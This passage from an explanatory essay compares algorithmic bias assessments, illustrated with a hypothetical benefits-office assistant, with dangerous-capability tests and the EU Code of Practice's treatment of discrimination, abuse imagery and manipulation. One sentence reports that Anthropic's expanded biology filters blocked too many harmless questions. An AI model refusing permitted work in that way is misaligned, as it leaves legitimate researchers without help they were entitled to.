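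Under Canada's directive, a department would have to test the same assistant for bias before using it, because it helps officials make decisions.

### What a bias metric and a capability test leave out

If the office does look for bias, it has to choose what to measure, and the choice affects what it finds. Watkins and colleagues warned that an impact is only a proxy for a harm. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, published in 2021 by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, explains that the people who build a system and the people who judge it negotiate what counts as an impact. Metcalf and colleagues worry that organisations will settle on measurements that suit their own procedures but are too far from what people experience.

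The benefits office might check whether the assistant marks the same share of each group's claims as urgent. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims each from the majority and the minority, and the assistant marks 200 of each as urgent, so the shares are equal. But if 200 of the majority's claims and 300 of the minority's really are urgent, at least 100 minority families with urgent claims are in the slow pile. The office could find this by comparing the proportion of each group's urgent claims that the assistant misses, but only if somebody has reread the claims to establish which were urgent.

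Even the better metric covers only the pile of claims. It doesn't show which families lost their homes during the extra four weeks, or who gave up on applying because a cousin had waited so long. It also can't settle whether the office should use software to sort emergency claims at all. An office that doesn't record ethnicity, as many in Europe don't, can't calculate either figure.

A dangerous-capability test is even further removed from the harm. Testers may find that a model is good at fixing failed laboratory experiments. Whether that leads to an epidemic depends on how many people would want to cause one, whether they could get the materials, and how quickly health authorities would respond. The number of attackers was also the least certain figure in the Heron example.

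Capability tests also don't measure the harm that safeguards do to legitimate users. For example, Anthropic's expanded biology filters blocked too many harmless questions, which hindered the researchers who had asked them.

The two measurements differ most in whether anyone can correct them. If claimants tell the office that its metric is missing something, the office can interview more of them and choose a better metric. Metcalf and colleagues recommend this because they want affected communities to help define impacts, so that impacts match the harms people experience as closely as possible. A capability test concerns an epidemic that hasn't happened, so nobody who has lived through it can point out what the test misses. Developers can partly make up for this with volunteer trials and reports of near misses, but the test could still greatly overstate or understate the risk for years without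 anyone finding out.

The drafting of the Code is an example of what Metcalf and colleagues describe. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the drafters changed which harms would count after hearing from companies, governments and campaigners, though discrimination by AI models had not become more or less harmful.

### Harms that moved elsewhere, and one that both families cover

The drafters never found a place in the upper tier for child sexual abuse material or for intimate images made without consent.

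Lawmakers then banned AI-made imagery of both kinds through the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A ban suits these images better than an assessment because there is no acceptable level of child abuse imagery for a company to define, and the harm has little to do with how advanced a model is.

Harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, but the drafters narrowed it. In the first draft, it covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By the European Commission's third draft, it meant distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made, causing significant harm on a large scale. This included large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity, age and disability.

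The third draft also proposed a test based on the AI Act's rules on systems, which prohibit AI systems that use certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A developer would have had to treat manipulation as a risk unless it could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that its model would enable a system to use these techniques, whatever the intentions of the people who built or used that system.

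Algorithmic impact assessments and systemic-risk assessments of frontier AI can overlap. Suppose criminals set up a chatbot that poses as the immigration office and persuades thousands of recent migrants to pay a fake fee. The developer of the underlying model has to start from the model's ability to persuade, but ends up considering the effect on a vulnerable group, much as an official assessing a welfare system would. If the chatbot reaches its victims through a very large social network, the company running the network has to assess the risk as well.

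The developer's duties toward the same group of people can therefore vary greatly depending on the harm. If its model could help criminals deceive members of an ethnic minority on a large scale, the developer has to assess that risk before release, set risk tiers for it and get outside evaluators to test for it. If the model instead puts their benefit claims in a slower queue, the developer may decide that it has nothing to assess.
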